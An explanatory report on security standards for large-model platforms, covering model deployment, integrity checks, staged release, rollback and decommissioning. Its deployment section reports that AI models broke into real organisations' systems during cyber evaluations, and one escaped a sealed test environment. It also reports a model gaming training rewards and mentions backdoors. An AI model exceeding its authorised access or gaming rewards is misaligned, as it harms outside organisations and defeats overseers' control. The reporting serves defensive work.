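# Security operations requirements for large-model platforms: lifecycle, access and monitoring

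## What a large-model platform is and which standards govern its operation

A large-model platform is the shared system of hardware, software and services on which organisations train, tune, host and serve large AI models. A large model, such as the language model behind a chatbot or coding assistant, consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training and serving such models takes many specialised chips, so teams and customers usually share machines. One platform can therefore hold the models, data and conversations of organisations that have no reason to trust each other.

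Security operations is the day-to-day work of keeping the platform safe. Staff install and upgrade models and software, retire old ones, decide who may access each part of the platform, keep records, watch for attacks and recover from them. General information-security standards already cover much of this work. Since 2023, standards bodies in Europe and China and at the United Nations have been writing documents specifically for systems that run AI.

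### The three layers

ETSI's technical specification TS 104 033, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), divides an "AI computing platform" into three layers. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is one of three bodies that the European Union recognises as European standards organisations. It uses the term for any computing platform that hosts AI applications in a data centre or at an edge site (a smaller installation near the people or machines that use the results). A large-model platform is an AI computing platform with large models and many users.

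The hardware layer has ordinary processors, but most of the arithmetic is done by accelerators, which are graphics processors (GPUs) or chips built for neural networks (NPUs). Memory and disks hold the weights and data, and network cards join servers into clusters. The basic software layer above it contains the operating system, the chip maker's software libraries, and the virtualisation software that splits one machine into several virtual machines or containers so that different customers can share it. The application enabling layer, at the top, contains deep-learning frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, toolkits for building applications, and the management module. These examples come from ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023), the report (GR SAI 009) on which the specification builds. The report treats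 the two lower layers as the core of the platform and the top one as optional, since its contents vary with the use.

Suppose an insurer has built a claims assistant on a hosted model. A customer's question reaches the application enabling layer, where a framework turns it into numbers and calls the model. The basic software assigns the job to an accelerator, which combines those numbers with the model's weights to generate the answer step by step. Meanwhile, the weights and the question are both in the machine's memory. Unless the platform protects data in use, someone who controls the operating system may be able to read them there, however carefully the insurer wrote its application. One reason ETSI gave for studying the platform separately is that attackers who take it over control every application on it.

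### Users, roles and assets

The operator runs the platform and employs its administrators. A model provider trains or tunes models and puts them on the platform. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, defines the role similarly in its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), and includes those who distribute models for others to build on. An application provider, like the insurer above, builds a product on a model. A tenant is a customer or team that shares the platform with others but must stay isolated from them, so a model provider or an application provider is often a tenant too. One company can fill every role, with its own departments as tenants.

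An organisation that only uses AI services is still responsible for controls on its internal security, privacy and compliance risks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026).

ETSI's 2023 report distinguishes security functionalities, which run automatically, from security services, which a user has to call. The check on a program's integrity when it starts is a functionality. Encryption of a model file is a service, so the platform supplies the tool, but the file stays unencrypted if the model provider never calls it. An annex to the 2026 specification recommends that encryption and decryption run automatically according to the user's identity, which would shift some of the responsibility to the platform.

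The parts of a platform worth attacking are called AI assets. ETSI uses the term for anything relevant to AI that has value for an organisation, such as models, datasets and training scripts. A training script is the program that controls how a model learns. It contains the loss function, which measures the model's errors during training, and other design choices that can shorten training and improve the result. A competitor who stole the script would not have to repeat the research behind it, even without the model's weights.

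### The threat list

ETSI adopted the 2023 report's threat analysis unchanged in its 2026 specification. The analysis lists 16 threats to the platform itself, grouped into seven categories, and 21 threats to the assets on it. ETSI warned that neither list is exhaustive.

| Category | What the attacker does | Number of threats |
|---|---|---|
| Physical destruction | Destroys the machines by fire, water or force | 1 |
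| Outsider manipulation | Enters through a physical port, a remote interface or a known vulnerability | 3 |
| Insider manipulation | Uses a legitimate account to gain further permissions, or a legitimate virtual machine, container or device to reach another user's resources | 2 |
| Tampering | Alters the system clock, alters firmware or software, or installs malicious software | 3 |
| Data attack | Steals disks, or changes or deletes what they hold | 2 |
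| Communication attack | Floods an interface with traffic, exploits a flaw in it, eavesdrops, or impersonates another party | 4 |
| Occupation | Takes complete control by physical means or by deceiving people | 1 |

Nine of the 16 harm AI assets only indirectly. For example, an attacker who raises the permissions of an ordinary account can then try to steal a model. The system clock is perhaps the least obvious target. If it is wrong, the order and detail of log entries become unreliable, which can help an intruder escape an audit.

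Of the 21 threats to assets, eight concern the model, six the training data, five the training script, one the test data and one the inference data (the inputs on which a finished model runs). An attacker can copy or alter the model's weights on disk, or in memory while the model runs. An attacker can also replace the model with a forged one, or recover a deleted model that was not properly erased. Tampering with training data can weaken the model or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen input. Tampering with test data does not change the model, but may hide its faults.

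The list is weaker on attacks that need no break-in. None of the 37 entries describes someone copying a model by sending it many queries and learning from the answers, even though the 2026 specification recommends a service to detect this. The list also has no entry in which the attacker is an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools. The two insider threats are the closest match, since an agent, like an insider, works with legitimate accounts and resources.

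The table also has gaps at its two ends, physical destruction and complete takeover. ETSI left methods against both out of its 2023 report, which covers only security requirements and technology. The threat analysis includes an attacker who gains full control by tricking an employee, but the report has no countermeasure aimed at that threat. An operator using this framework would need to find guidance on building security and staff training elsewhere.

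### Platform security and the safety of answers

Platform security concerns who can read, change or stop what runs on the machines. Standards bodies treat harmful or unlawful answers from a model as a separate problem, in different documents. One example is China's national standard on generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated the draft. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) notes that the standard deals with some cybersecurity concerns but is mainly about keeping AI from producing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography and defamation to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. The final text has much more than the draft on training data, such as procedures for keeping out personal information. The CSET translators were unsure how far anyone could enforce its stricter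 measures in such a competitive industry.

Platform security and the safety of a model's answers are separate problems. An operator could meet every requirement for platform security and still serve a model that explains how to make a poison. A model that refuses such requests could also sit on a server from which any employee can copy it. The two problems overlap when someone alters the model's weights, because this changes its answers. ETSI expects such tampering to have the worst consequences in safety-critical uses, such as cars and e-health.

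### How a standard binds

In a technical specification, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A platform has to meet every "shall" item to conform, but it can conform without meeting the "should" items. ETSI's drafting rules forbid "must" except in direct quotations, so whether a clause is binding depends on which of the other two verbs it uses.

The 2023 report is a study that makes recommendations, and its list of defined verbs does not include "shall". Three years later, ETSI turned some of those recommendations into requirements by changing "should" to "shall". These include secure boot, which checks at start-up that nobody has altered the system's software, and the ban on remote access for accounts with root privilege (unlimited rights over the system). Intrusion detection remains a recommendation. Checking that the model itself is intact before it runs is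 also only recommended, which is surprising in a document about AI platforms.

Some requirements in the ETSI specification apply only if a platform follows a recommendation. For example, a platform should offer a service that provides a model bill of materials, a verifiable record of what a model was built from and how. If it does, the service shall give users an interface for submitting information and return a proof that the information is authentic. ETSI describes the security modules and the messages between them in detail in annexes it labels informative, and it treats the connection points between modules as advisory because nobody can test them from outside.

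The specification's requirements, which ETSI (2026) called "mandatory" when it announced the document on 2 June 2026, bind only suppliers who claim conformity. The specification does not oblige anyone to make that claim, but a law, a regulator or a customer's contract can. ETSI also said the specification supports compliance with the EU AI Act, but its disclaimer gives no warranty that the document "conforms to any law".

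The prefix of a Chinese standard's number shows its status. GB marks a national standard, and the added T stands for *tuijian*, "recommended". In its newsletter, CCSA (2026), the China Communications Standards Association describes a GB/T standard on metro platform screen doors as recommended, and a GB/T standard for AI platforms has the same formal rank. Guidance ranks below GB/T standards. An example is *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft of general principles for the secure use of AI from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260's secretariat describes the series that includes the draft as technical documents related to standards.

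### Present status of the platform standards

ETSI published TS 104 033 in May 2026 for designers of AI computing platforms, so it is of limited use as an operations manual. For example, it requires the platform to protect its logs from unauthorised access but leaves the operator to decide who reads them and how often. The specification also applies the provisions of EN 303 645, ETSI's baseline for consumer devices such as smart-home products, which covers matters like software updates and vulnerability reports. It recommends support for EN 304 223, ETSI's baseline for AI models and systems, which runs from secure design to decommissioning.

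China's counterpart, GB/T 45958-2025, is a framework for AI computing platforms that took effect earlier. TC260 issued it on 1 August 2025, and it has been in force since 1 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an entry in a digital regulation tracker. The committee had released a draft on 15 May 2023, with two months for comments. According to the law firm Akin's *Information Security Technology AI Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023), the draft gave guidance for designing and building such platforms and a reference for users who want to apply their security modules and service interfaces. The draft's English title is nearly the same as that of the report ETSI had published three months earlier, and it pairs modules with interfaces in a similar way. TC260 worked on the draft for more than two further years before issuing the final standard.

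ITU-T, the standardisation arm of the UN's International Telecommunication Union, has two relevant texts in progress. *Security requirements for artificial intelligence systems* (2023), the future Recommendation X.2211, covers AI systems as a whole, in six stages from planning and data preparation to operation and maintenance. Its listed supporters are all Korean. ITU-T "determined" the text on 10 June 2026, which means that the responsible study group considers the draft mature enough to put to member states. Approval is a later step. The work programme still listed the text as "determined" when the entry was last updated, on 15 October 2026.

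The other text, ITU-T's *Security requirements for Artificial Intelligence cloud platform* (2025), is closer to the subject but at a much earlier stage. The draft (working name X.sr-AIcp) is supported by China Mobile, Beijing Jiaotong University and Pengcheng Labs. Its premise is that security requirements for ordinary cloud platforms are insufficient for AI services, so it concentrates on the threats that AI adds at each level of service, from rented infrastructure up to "model as a service", in which customers rent the use of a model. ITU-T listed it as under study in January 2026 and plans to finish it in September 2027. An existing Recommendation with a similar name, ITU-T's *Technical specification for artificial intelligence cloud platforms* (2025), is a functional specification of the modules a cloud platform needs to deploy models.

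China also has industry and association standards for parts of the platform. *数据中心人工智能加速芯片安全技术规范* (2025), from the Cyber Security Association of China (CSAC), covers the security of AI accelerator chips in data centres and took effect on 28 May 2026. The telecommunications industry standard YD/T 7114-2026 covers platforms that process data for large models. It includes security safeguards and requirements for taking in, processing, managing and supplying data, according to *54项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表* (2026), a summary list of 54 industry standards.

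China is also planning standards for running large-model platforms. In March 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a draft plan, *2025年第三批行业标准制修订计划* (2025), which includes three projects on platforms for training and developing large models, for operating and maintaining their computing resources, and for managing models as assets. The ministry allotted twelve months to each project and labelled each "recommended". None of the three titles mentions security.

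## Deploying and upgrading models and platform software

Suppose the model provider behind the insurer's claims assistant has trained a new version and put the weights in a model registry, a catalogue that holds every version of a model with a record of its origin. Before customers can use the new version, the operator approves the change, checks that the file is the one the provider trained, loads it on a machine whose software is intact, and tries it on a small share of real requests. If something goes wrong, the operator restores the old version.

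ETSI's specification covers the checks on files and machines, but not approval or staged release. The AI Controls Matrix, a voluntary catalogue of controls in 18 domains, gives the fullest guidance on those. Its advice for platform operators is in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026). An orchestrated service provider is a company that supplies AI platforms and the software that connects models to a customer's systems.

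### Approval

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidance, each change request contains version information, test evidence, a risk assessment and a rollback plan. Staff from several departments, such as engineering, security and compliance, sign the request, and the platform's access roles determine who may sign. The operator stores the approved state, called the baseline, where any tampering will show, with a record of who changed what, when and why. The baseline includes the model version, training datasets, training settings, infrastructure and access rights. Monitoring tools compare the running system with the baseline and alert staff to any difference.

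If a change materially affects a tenant, the operator also needs the tenant's authorisation, so the insurer should hear about a new model before the model starts answering claims. But the operator can get this authorisation through the service contract, where a broad clause may cover every later upgrade.

Approval stops an engineer from deploying an untested version alone. But it is only as reliable as the test evidence, and a backdoor that reacts to one chosen input doesn't change ordinary test results. Reviewers can also dismiss a problem that software has already found. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an example. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly in reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks that reward success. By spring 2026 it was producing these environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes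 to them for about a month, rebuilt its review process, and required every repaired environment to pass certification again before another training run. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix. Even so, human reviewers dismissed some automated warnings as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

The matrix allows emergency changes to be made first and approved and reviewed afterwards. The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends a "break-glass" mechanism that lets two authorised people together bypass a check, such as the one on a software package's signature. The bypass expires automatically and leaves a permanent log entry. An attacker who controls two approvers' accounts could still use it, as could two employees who mistake a false alarm for an emergency.

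### Hashes and signatures

The operator has to make sure that it loads the version the approvers accepted. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single weight produces a different string. The provider computes the hash of the weights and signs it with a private key. The platform computes the hash again and checks the signature with the provider's public key. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, nobody has changed the file since someone with the provider's key signed it.

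ETSI recommends this kind of check in clause 5.1.3.2, under which a platform should support verifying a model's integrity before the model performs an inference task. Clause 5.2.2 also recommends a service that cryptographically checks models and datasets before anyone deploys or uses them.

The clauses do not specify how often to check the weights. Hashing hundreds of gigabytes before every request would be far too slow, so a platform would probably check the weights when it loads them. It would then miss any change an attacker later makes in memory, which ETSI lists as a threat.

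A valid signature also does not show what happened before the provider signed the model. If someone planted a backdoor during training, the provider will sign the backdoored model like any other. An attacker could also substitute an older version that has a known flaw but a valid signature, so the platform needs to check the version against the approved baseline as well.

### The model bill of materials

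The bill of materials fills part of this gap by recording how the model was made. According to ETSI's Annex E, it can include the training and test datasets, the pretrained model the developer started from, the model's structure, and measured properties such as accuracy. An example in Annex D adds the training server and the organisation that ran the tests. The operator can check the record before deployment and refuse a version derived, for example, from a pretrained model with a known backdoor. If researchers later find that a public dataset was poisoned, the operator can look up which of its models were trained on it.

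During training, the application sends each piece of information for the record to the platform's bill-of-materials module. A separate integrity module computes a hash or signature for it, using a key that the platform supplies and protects. The application gets back a "proof manifest", which anyone with the right tools can check later.

The proof shows that nobody has changed the record since the application submitted it, but not that the record was accurate to begin with. A provider that leaves out an embarrassing dataset will still get a valid proof of its incomplete list. The tools for checking are also immature. ETSI left the manifest format out of the specification and acknowledged that the format must be standardised before bills of materials can be widely used.

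A bill of materials can also help an attacker, because it shows which components a model depends on, making a targeted attack quicker and cheaper. ETSI therefore advises against listing everything. It suggests dividing the items into public and private classes, and protecting the private class with strict access control and encryption or hardware protection. This is sensible, but a tenant who sees only the public items may not be able to tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects the model it uses.

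### Secure boot of the host

A signature check is only as reliable as the operating system that performs it. If an attacker has altered the operating system, it can report that any file is genuine. Secure boot protects against this by verifying each component before it runs. The processor first runs a small piece of code that an attacker cannot rewrite. This code verifies and starts the next component, which does the same for the one after it, until the operating system is running.

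Clause 5.1.3.1 of ETSI's specification requires a platform to "support and implement a secure boot mechanism". This is stricter than ETSI's baseline for consumer devices, which only recommends its provisions on software integrity.

An accelerator has its own firmware, which a check of the host computer alone does not cover. Annex B of the specification describes a second piece of trusted start-up code on each accelerator. But the annex is informative, not binding, and clause 5.1.3.1 does not mention accelerators, so a supplier could argue that secure boot of the host is enough.

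The specification also describes remote attestation, which lets a machine prove to a remote party what software it started with. A protected hardware component stores a hash of each piece of software as the machine starts, and can report these hashes to the remote party. A model provider could use the report to withhold the key to its encrypted weights from a machine with the wrong software. ETSI gives attestation as an example of how to meet the secure-boot requirement but does not require it.

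Secure boot catches altered firmware and operating systems at start-up. It does not detect attacks on a machine that is already running, and a server may run for months between restarts without being checked. It also allows genuine software with a known vulnerability to start. To address such vulnerabilities, TC260's draft guide advises operators, when deploying, to test the hardware, software and third-party tools they need and make sure that none contains a known, exploitable and unrepaired flaw. It also advises them to track newly reported flaws and guard against backdoors from suppliers.

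The rest of the draft's deployment advice depends on where the model runs:

- In a public cloud, the operator encrypts data in transit and in storage and runs the model in isolated containers. For highly sensitive uses, the draft recommends confidential computing, which protects data while the machine processes it.
- In a private cloud, the operator classifies its data and sets separate permissions for computing power, storage and applications.
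- On a local server, the operator needs firewalls, intrusion detection and protection against malicious code.
- On a user's own device, the user's data should in principle stay there.

### Separate environments for training, testing and live use

GB/T 45654-2025, the Chinese standard on generative AI services, requires providers to separate the environment where they train a model from the one where the model answers users, to prevent incidents such as data leaks and improper access. In CSET's translation, the separation may be physical, such as different servers with no shared hardware, or logical, such as separate memory, different virtual networks, or access lists that restrict traffic between the two environments.

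With this separation, an intruder who breaks into the public service has no direct path to the training data, and a researcher's experiment is less likely to disturb the live model. However, one wrong setting can undo logical separation. Under the standard's reference method, assessors check whether the provider has adopted separation measures, but the method does not include trying to get from one environment into the other.

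The clause also covers only training and live use, but providers test new models in a third environment, which may need isolation even more. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends keeping development, testing and production apart, but it does so in its encryption guidance, mainly to keep keys and model data from crossing between them.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) analyses four incidents in 2026 in which models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during tests. Before it releases a model, Anthropic measures how well the model can attack computer systems, using exercises with fictional targets. An outside partner had built the environments for these exercises. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In its first report, on 30 July, Anthropic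 attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with the partner.

Anthropic learned of the incidents only when it reviewed old records. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), it reviewed them after OpenAI disclosed that some OpenAI models had accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, during testing. The first search covered about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, which dated from January and came to light in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

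In August Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks partners to block internet access by default, allow connections only to the model's interface, and verify these settings before every evaluation. The company had spent months hardening its own platform and had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, but this work did not cover evaluations, especially those that third parties ran. An operator with the same arrangement would have to extend its isolation requirements to partners by contract, because its own settings do not apply to their machines.

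Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. It also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their targets were real and taking harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Correct settings might not be enough to contain such a model. In the case OpenAI disclosed, the models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic therefore also wants partners to have the model look for weaknesses in its test environment first, offline and under close human supervision.

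It is unclear whether a platform standard would have caught the mistake. ETSI requires a platform to exchange AI data only with identified, authenticated and authorised parties, and an open internet connection is hard to reconcile with that requirement. But an assessor who examines a platform's design may not check how a customer configures a single test on it.

### Staged release

After these checks, the operator knows that the file is genuine and that the model passed its tests, but not how the model will behave with real requests. In a staged release, the operator sends a small share of requests, perhaps 1%, to the new version and the rest to the old one. If the new version does no worse, the operator raises its share step by step. Engineers call the first stage a canary deployment.

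The Cloud Security Alliance recommends canary deployments to test changes under real workloads "without exposing users to risk". This is too optimistic, because customers whose requests go to the new version are exposed. To avoid exposing them, the operator would have to send copies of real requests to the new version and discard its answers.

The size of the trial determines which faults it can find. Suppose the claims assistant handles a million requests a day, and that the new version has a fault that reveals another customer's details once in every 10,000 requests, at random. A 1% trial receives 10,000 requests in a day. The chance that any one request passes without the fault is 0.9999, so the chance that all 10,000 do is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times:

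1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 0.63

The fault therefore has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once during the trial. In more than one trial in three, the operator would see nothing wrong and proceed to full release, where the fault would occur about 100 times a day. The operator would need about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, and about 46,000 for a 99% chance.

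By the same arithmetic, if 10,000 requests pass without a fault, the operator can rule out only fault rates above about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At a million requests a day, up to about 300 could still fail daily.

Real trials usually do worse than this because monitoring misses some faults. If it recognises only half of the cases, the chance of catching the fault in 10,000 requests falls from 63% to 39%. Faults also tend to cluster, so one that affects only claims in a particular language, or appears only at the end of the month, may not occur in a one-day trial. A longer trial may not expose a backdoor, because the attacker can wait until full release to send the trigger.

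ETSI's specification, GB/T 45654-2025 and TC260's draft guide do not cover staged release. The AI Controls Matrix recommends it but sets no minimum share or duration, so the operator has to work these out from the rarest fault it cannot accept.

### Rollback

Operators can quickly return to the old version only if they prepared before the upgrade. The Cloud Security Alliance advises operators to save the previous state, including the system configuration and the model weights, with every approved change. The deployment software should return to that state automatically if a health check fails, the new version breaks a policy, or its measured performance gets worse. Operators should also test the rollback procedure regularly.

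It is important to save the configuration together with the weights. An operator that restores last month's weights but keeps this month's instructions to the model deploys a combination that nobody has tested.

Under TC260's draft guide, operators plan for version rollback, emergency shutdown and immediate human takeover before development begins. ETSI requires a platform to be able to back up and recover its system configuration, but the requirement does not mention earlier versions of a model. Rolling back a faulty upgrade is simpler than restoring service after an attack, because the attack may also have compromised the saved copies.

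A rollback cannot retrieve data that the new version has already leaked, and it may bring back a flaw that the upgrade fixed. It also requires the operator to keep the old weights, which delays the deletion of replaced versions and leaves a second set of weights that could be stolen.

Developers can roll back training too. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that the model was earning rewards without doing the tasks properly. It resumed from a copy saved before the behaviour appeared and changed the training environments to prevent the model from learning it again.

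### Reassessment after an update

Under GB/T 45654-2025, a provider needs a safety management strategy for model updates and a mechanism for doing a new in-house safety assessment after each important update. Assessors look for a record of each of these assessments, according to CSET's translation. The standard does not define "important", so the provider decides which updates count and has an incentive to call an update minor to avoid a new assessment.

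The standard's reference tests are better at measuring general behaviour than at finding rare faults. Assessors put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of 31 listed risks, such as discrimination or the disclosure of trade secrets. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 answers has about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000. Even if it did, one bad answer would not bring the model below the 90% mark. This estimate is rough because test questions are meant to provoke bad answers, unlike ordinary requests.

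Under TC260's draft guide, operators repeat their safety tests every year and whenever monitoring shows a small change in risk. After a serious incident, or a significant change in the application's use, capability or scale, they test whether the safety design still works and, if it does not, return to the planning stage to redesign it. The guide therefore covers a case that GB/T 45654-2025 leaves out, in which the insurer starts using an unchanged model to approve payments.

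Either kind of reassessment finds only problems that its tests cover. Anthropic conceded that its pre-release testing had given no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the four incidents, and it has since added tests based on those incidents. In a simulated version of the most serious one, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. An operator that checked only whether the new version was better than the old one would have approved both.

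### Patches, new weights and changed prompts

An upgrade can be a security patch for the platform's software, a new set of model weights, or a change to the text and filters around the model. The standards treat these very differently, perhaps partly because of how they define their subject. For example, TC260's draft guide uses a definition of "large-model platform" that excludes the model itself.

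| Upgrade | ETSI specification (TS 104 033) | GB/T 45654-2025 | January 2026 draft guide | AI Controls Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Applies the update provisions of a consumer-device standard | Requires regular audits that find and fix flaws in frameworks and code | No known, exploitable flaws at deployment | Covers it as a software change |
| New weights | Recommends integrity checks; no retest | Requires reassessment after important updates | Retest yearly and when risk changes | Names model versions and weights |
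| Changed prompt or filter | No specific rule | Reassessment clause covers models only | Retest yearly and when risk changes | Covers it as a configuration change |

For patches, ETSI relies on the section of EN 303 645 called "Keep software updated". Annex A of the platform specification lists 19 provisions from that section, 7 mandatory and 12 recommended. All but two apply only under certain conditions, for example if the device can receive updates over a network. The annex is a blank copy of a form that suppliers fill in. ETSI did not explain how the provisions apply to a data centre, and the conditions still refer to "the consumer IoT device". In the table where ETSI matches the consumer standard to its own clauses, the row for software updates is blank.

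Patching a cluster during a training run that lasts weeks is harder than patching a doorbell camera, because the operator has to choose between interrupting the run and leaving a known flaw open. The specification gives no guidance on this choice. A further annex maps the platform specification to EN 304 223, ETSI's baseline for AI systems. Under maintenance, the annex lists only two provisions, on logging and on detecting changes in behaviour.

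GB/T 45654-2025 is more specific about models that run on users' own devices. Providers must fix security flaws in these models promptly, for example by issuing patches. When a major update is available, they must repeatedly remind users who have not updated for a long time.

Prompts and filters have the weakest coverage. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an application adds to every request, and a filter blocks certain inputs or answers. An operator can change either in seconds and considerably alter the assistant's behaviour, but the model's weights stay the same, so their hash and signature still match.

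The Chinese standard encourages frequent changes of this kind. Providers of on-device models have to update their lists of blocked keywords regularly, but the clause on reassessment mentions only model updates. ETSI expects the bill-of-materials service to help document the life cycle of "models, datasets and prompts", but its examples of what a bill of materials contains do not include prompts. The Cloud Security Alliance's change-control rules apply to any configuration change that could affect a customer, which would include a new prompt, although its list of what belongs in the baseline does not name prompts or filters. An operator that wants to detect an unapproved change to the insurer's prompt therefore has to add the prompt to the baseline.

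## Retiring models, data and hardware

An operator retires a model when a better one replaces it, when it has a fault that nobody can fix, or when the business that used it ends. Suppose the insurer's claims assistant has moved to a new model. Closing the old model's endpoint, the network address to which applications send requests, stops it from answering but leaves the weights, customer data and access credentials in place. The operator still has to revoke the credentials and encryption keys, delete or archive the weights and data, wipe the machines, and keep any records that a court or an investigator may need.

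### Moving users to another model

Under TC260's draft guide, the operator first assesses whether retirement is necessary and feasible and whom it will affect. The operator then shares a retirement plan with users, partners and the authorities. It keeps the service running until existing users have moved, so that a sudden stop does not endanger people or property.

Moving is hardest for tenants that have tuned a model on their own data, because the tuned version is usually retired with the original. OpenAI scheduled 17 model identifiers for shutdown on 23 October 2026, fine-tuned models included, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). The tenant then has to tune and test a newer model, and may have to choose that model itself. Microsoft's Foundry platform is due to stop serving 29 models between 7 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, and its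 schedule names a replacement for only nine, by the count in KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027*.

TC260's draft sets no minimum notice period. ETSI's baseline for AI systems, EN 304 223, requires operators to tell users before they update a model, but has no such rule for retiring one.

### What the standards require at end of life

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) has two mandatory ("shall") provisions on end of life. A developer or operator that decommissions a model or system must "securely delete applicable data and configuration details". One that transfers or shares ownership of a model or its training data must "securely dispose of these assets". In both cases it must involve the data custodians, the people or organisations that control permissions for the data.

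Both provisions are loosely worded. The decommissioning provision does not mention weights, although its heading refers to "data and model disposal", and ETSI does not define "applicable". Read literally, the transfer provision would require a company that shares ownership of a model to destroy the model it has just shared. ETSI probably means leftover copies, since its stated reason is that security problems can pass from one system to another. Neither provision sets a deadline, specifies a deletion method or requires proof.

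A separate provision requiring an inventory of all assets and their connections may be more useful in practice, because an operator can only delete the copies it knows about.

TC260's draft is more specific and requires the operator to dispose of model files, weights, training data, training settings, training scripts and the configuration of the running service so that nobody can recover or load them. The same applies to user and business data. The operator may archive what it needs to keep, but only the minimum, for a stated period, in isolated storage with restricted access. The draft gives no method for checking that deletion worked.

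*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, guidance from the American research organisation RAND, sorts security controls into 15 families and four phases: design, develop, deploy and operate. It places decommissioning only in the design and operate phases. Planning for deletion during design makes sense because the choice of storage determines how the operator can erase it later. But most copies of a model appear during development and deployment, so an operator using the guidance would have to track them under other families, such as data governance and version control, which cover all four phases.

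ETSI's platform specification, TS 104 033, has no decommissioning requirement. In March 2026, two months before publication, ETSI added an end-of-life entry to the annex that maps the specification to EN 304 223. The entry links that standard's transfer provision to the bill-of-materials service, which can help trace a model but not delete it. The annex omits the standard's decommissioning provision.

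The specification also applies a consumer-device rule on making user data easy to delete, but ETSI left the matching row in its table blank. The specification cites the same section of the consumer standard to support its backup requirement, although backups create more copies of data. The most useful feature for deletion is an interface, described in an informative annex, that lets tenants create and delete their encryption keys.

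### Cryptographic erasure

Overwriting a file is an unreliable way to delete it on modern drives. The standard American reference is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose current edition, SP 800-88 Revision 2, came out in September 2025. In the July draft of that edition, NIST gave the example of a drive that holds 1,024 GB but lets its user address only 900 GB. The drive moves data around internally to reduce wear, so parts of an old model may remain in the other 124 GB, where ordinary write commands cannot reach them, and a cloud tenant has no access to the physical drive at all.

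Cryptographic erasure avoids the problem by destroying a key and leaving the data where it is:

1. The platform generates a random data key and encrypts the weights before it writes them to any disk.
2. It encrypts the data key with another key, the wrapping key, which it keeps in protected hardware.
3. When a machine loads the model, the platform decrypts the data key and uses it to decrypt the weights in memory.
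4. At retirement, the operator stops every machine that runs the model and clears its memory.
5. The operator erases every copy of the data key. If only encrypted copies of the data key remain, it can erase every copy of the wrapping key instead.
6. Staff record which keys they erased, when and how.

The encrypted weights stay on the disk, but nobody can read them without the key. If the key has 128 random bits and the cipher has no flaw, an attacker testing a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

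Erasing an encryption key typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the model. It also makes backups the operator has forgotten unreadable, provided they contain only the encrypted file. But anyone with permission to delete keys could destroy a working model just as quickly. An operator can impose a waiting period before a deletion becomes final, but the weights remain recoverable until that period ends.

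### When destroying the key fails

Cryptographic erasure protects only data that was never stored on the disk unencrypted. NIST's draft advises against using it on a device if someone turned on encryption after storing sensitive data there, or if nobody knows whether that happened. Remnants of the unencrypted file may still be on the drive.

Cryptographic erasure also fails if a copy of the key survives. Operators often back up keys or deposit them with a third party to avoid losing data by accident, and anyone who finds such a copy can decrypt the old weights. Encryption software is a particular risk because it often stores its keys in ordinary files. NIST's draft recommends combining cryptographic erasure with another method unless the organisation is confident that it has destroyed every copy of the key.

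Tenants often hold their own keys, as ETSI recommends, so the operator may need their help to complete the erasure. In the final edition, NIST added guidance on when keys managed outside the storage device may be acceptable for erasure.

If several tenants' files share one encryption key, destroying that key erases all of them. SNIA (2024), a storage industry association, describes drives that can use a different key for each write command, so an owner can erase one person's file and leave the rest. A separate management system stores the keys, and the drive keeps its copies only while it has power.

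The result is also difficult to check, because the encrypted file looks the same before and after. The operator has to rely on its records of the keys and on the manufacturer's account of how the drive handles them.

### Wiping drives and accelerators

Hardware needs separate treatment when it leaves the operator's control, which can happen long before a model retires. NIST's draft treats a drive as outside the organisation's control if the owner exchanges it under warranty and will not get it back. The owner of a failed drive may be unable to send it an erase command, so physical destruction may be the only option. Even then, the draft advises against shredding or pulverising drives that held anything but the least sensitive data, because modern drives store data so densely that fragments may still be readable.

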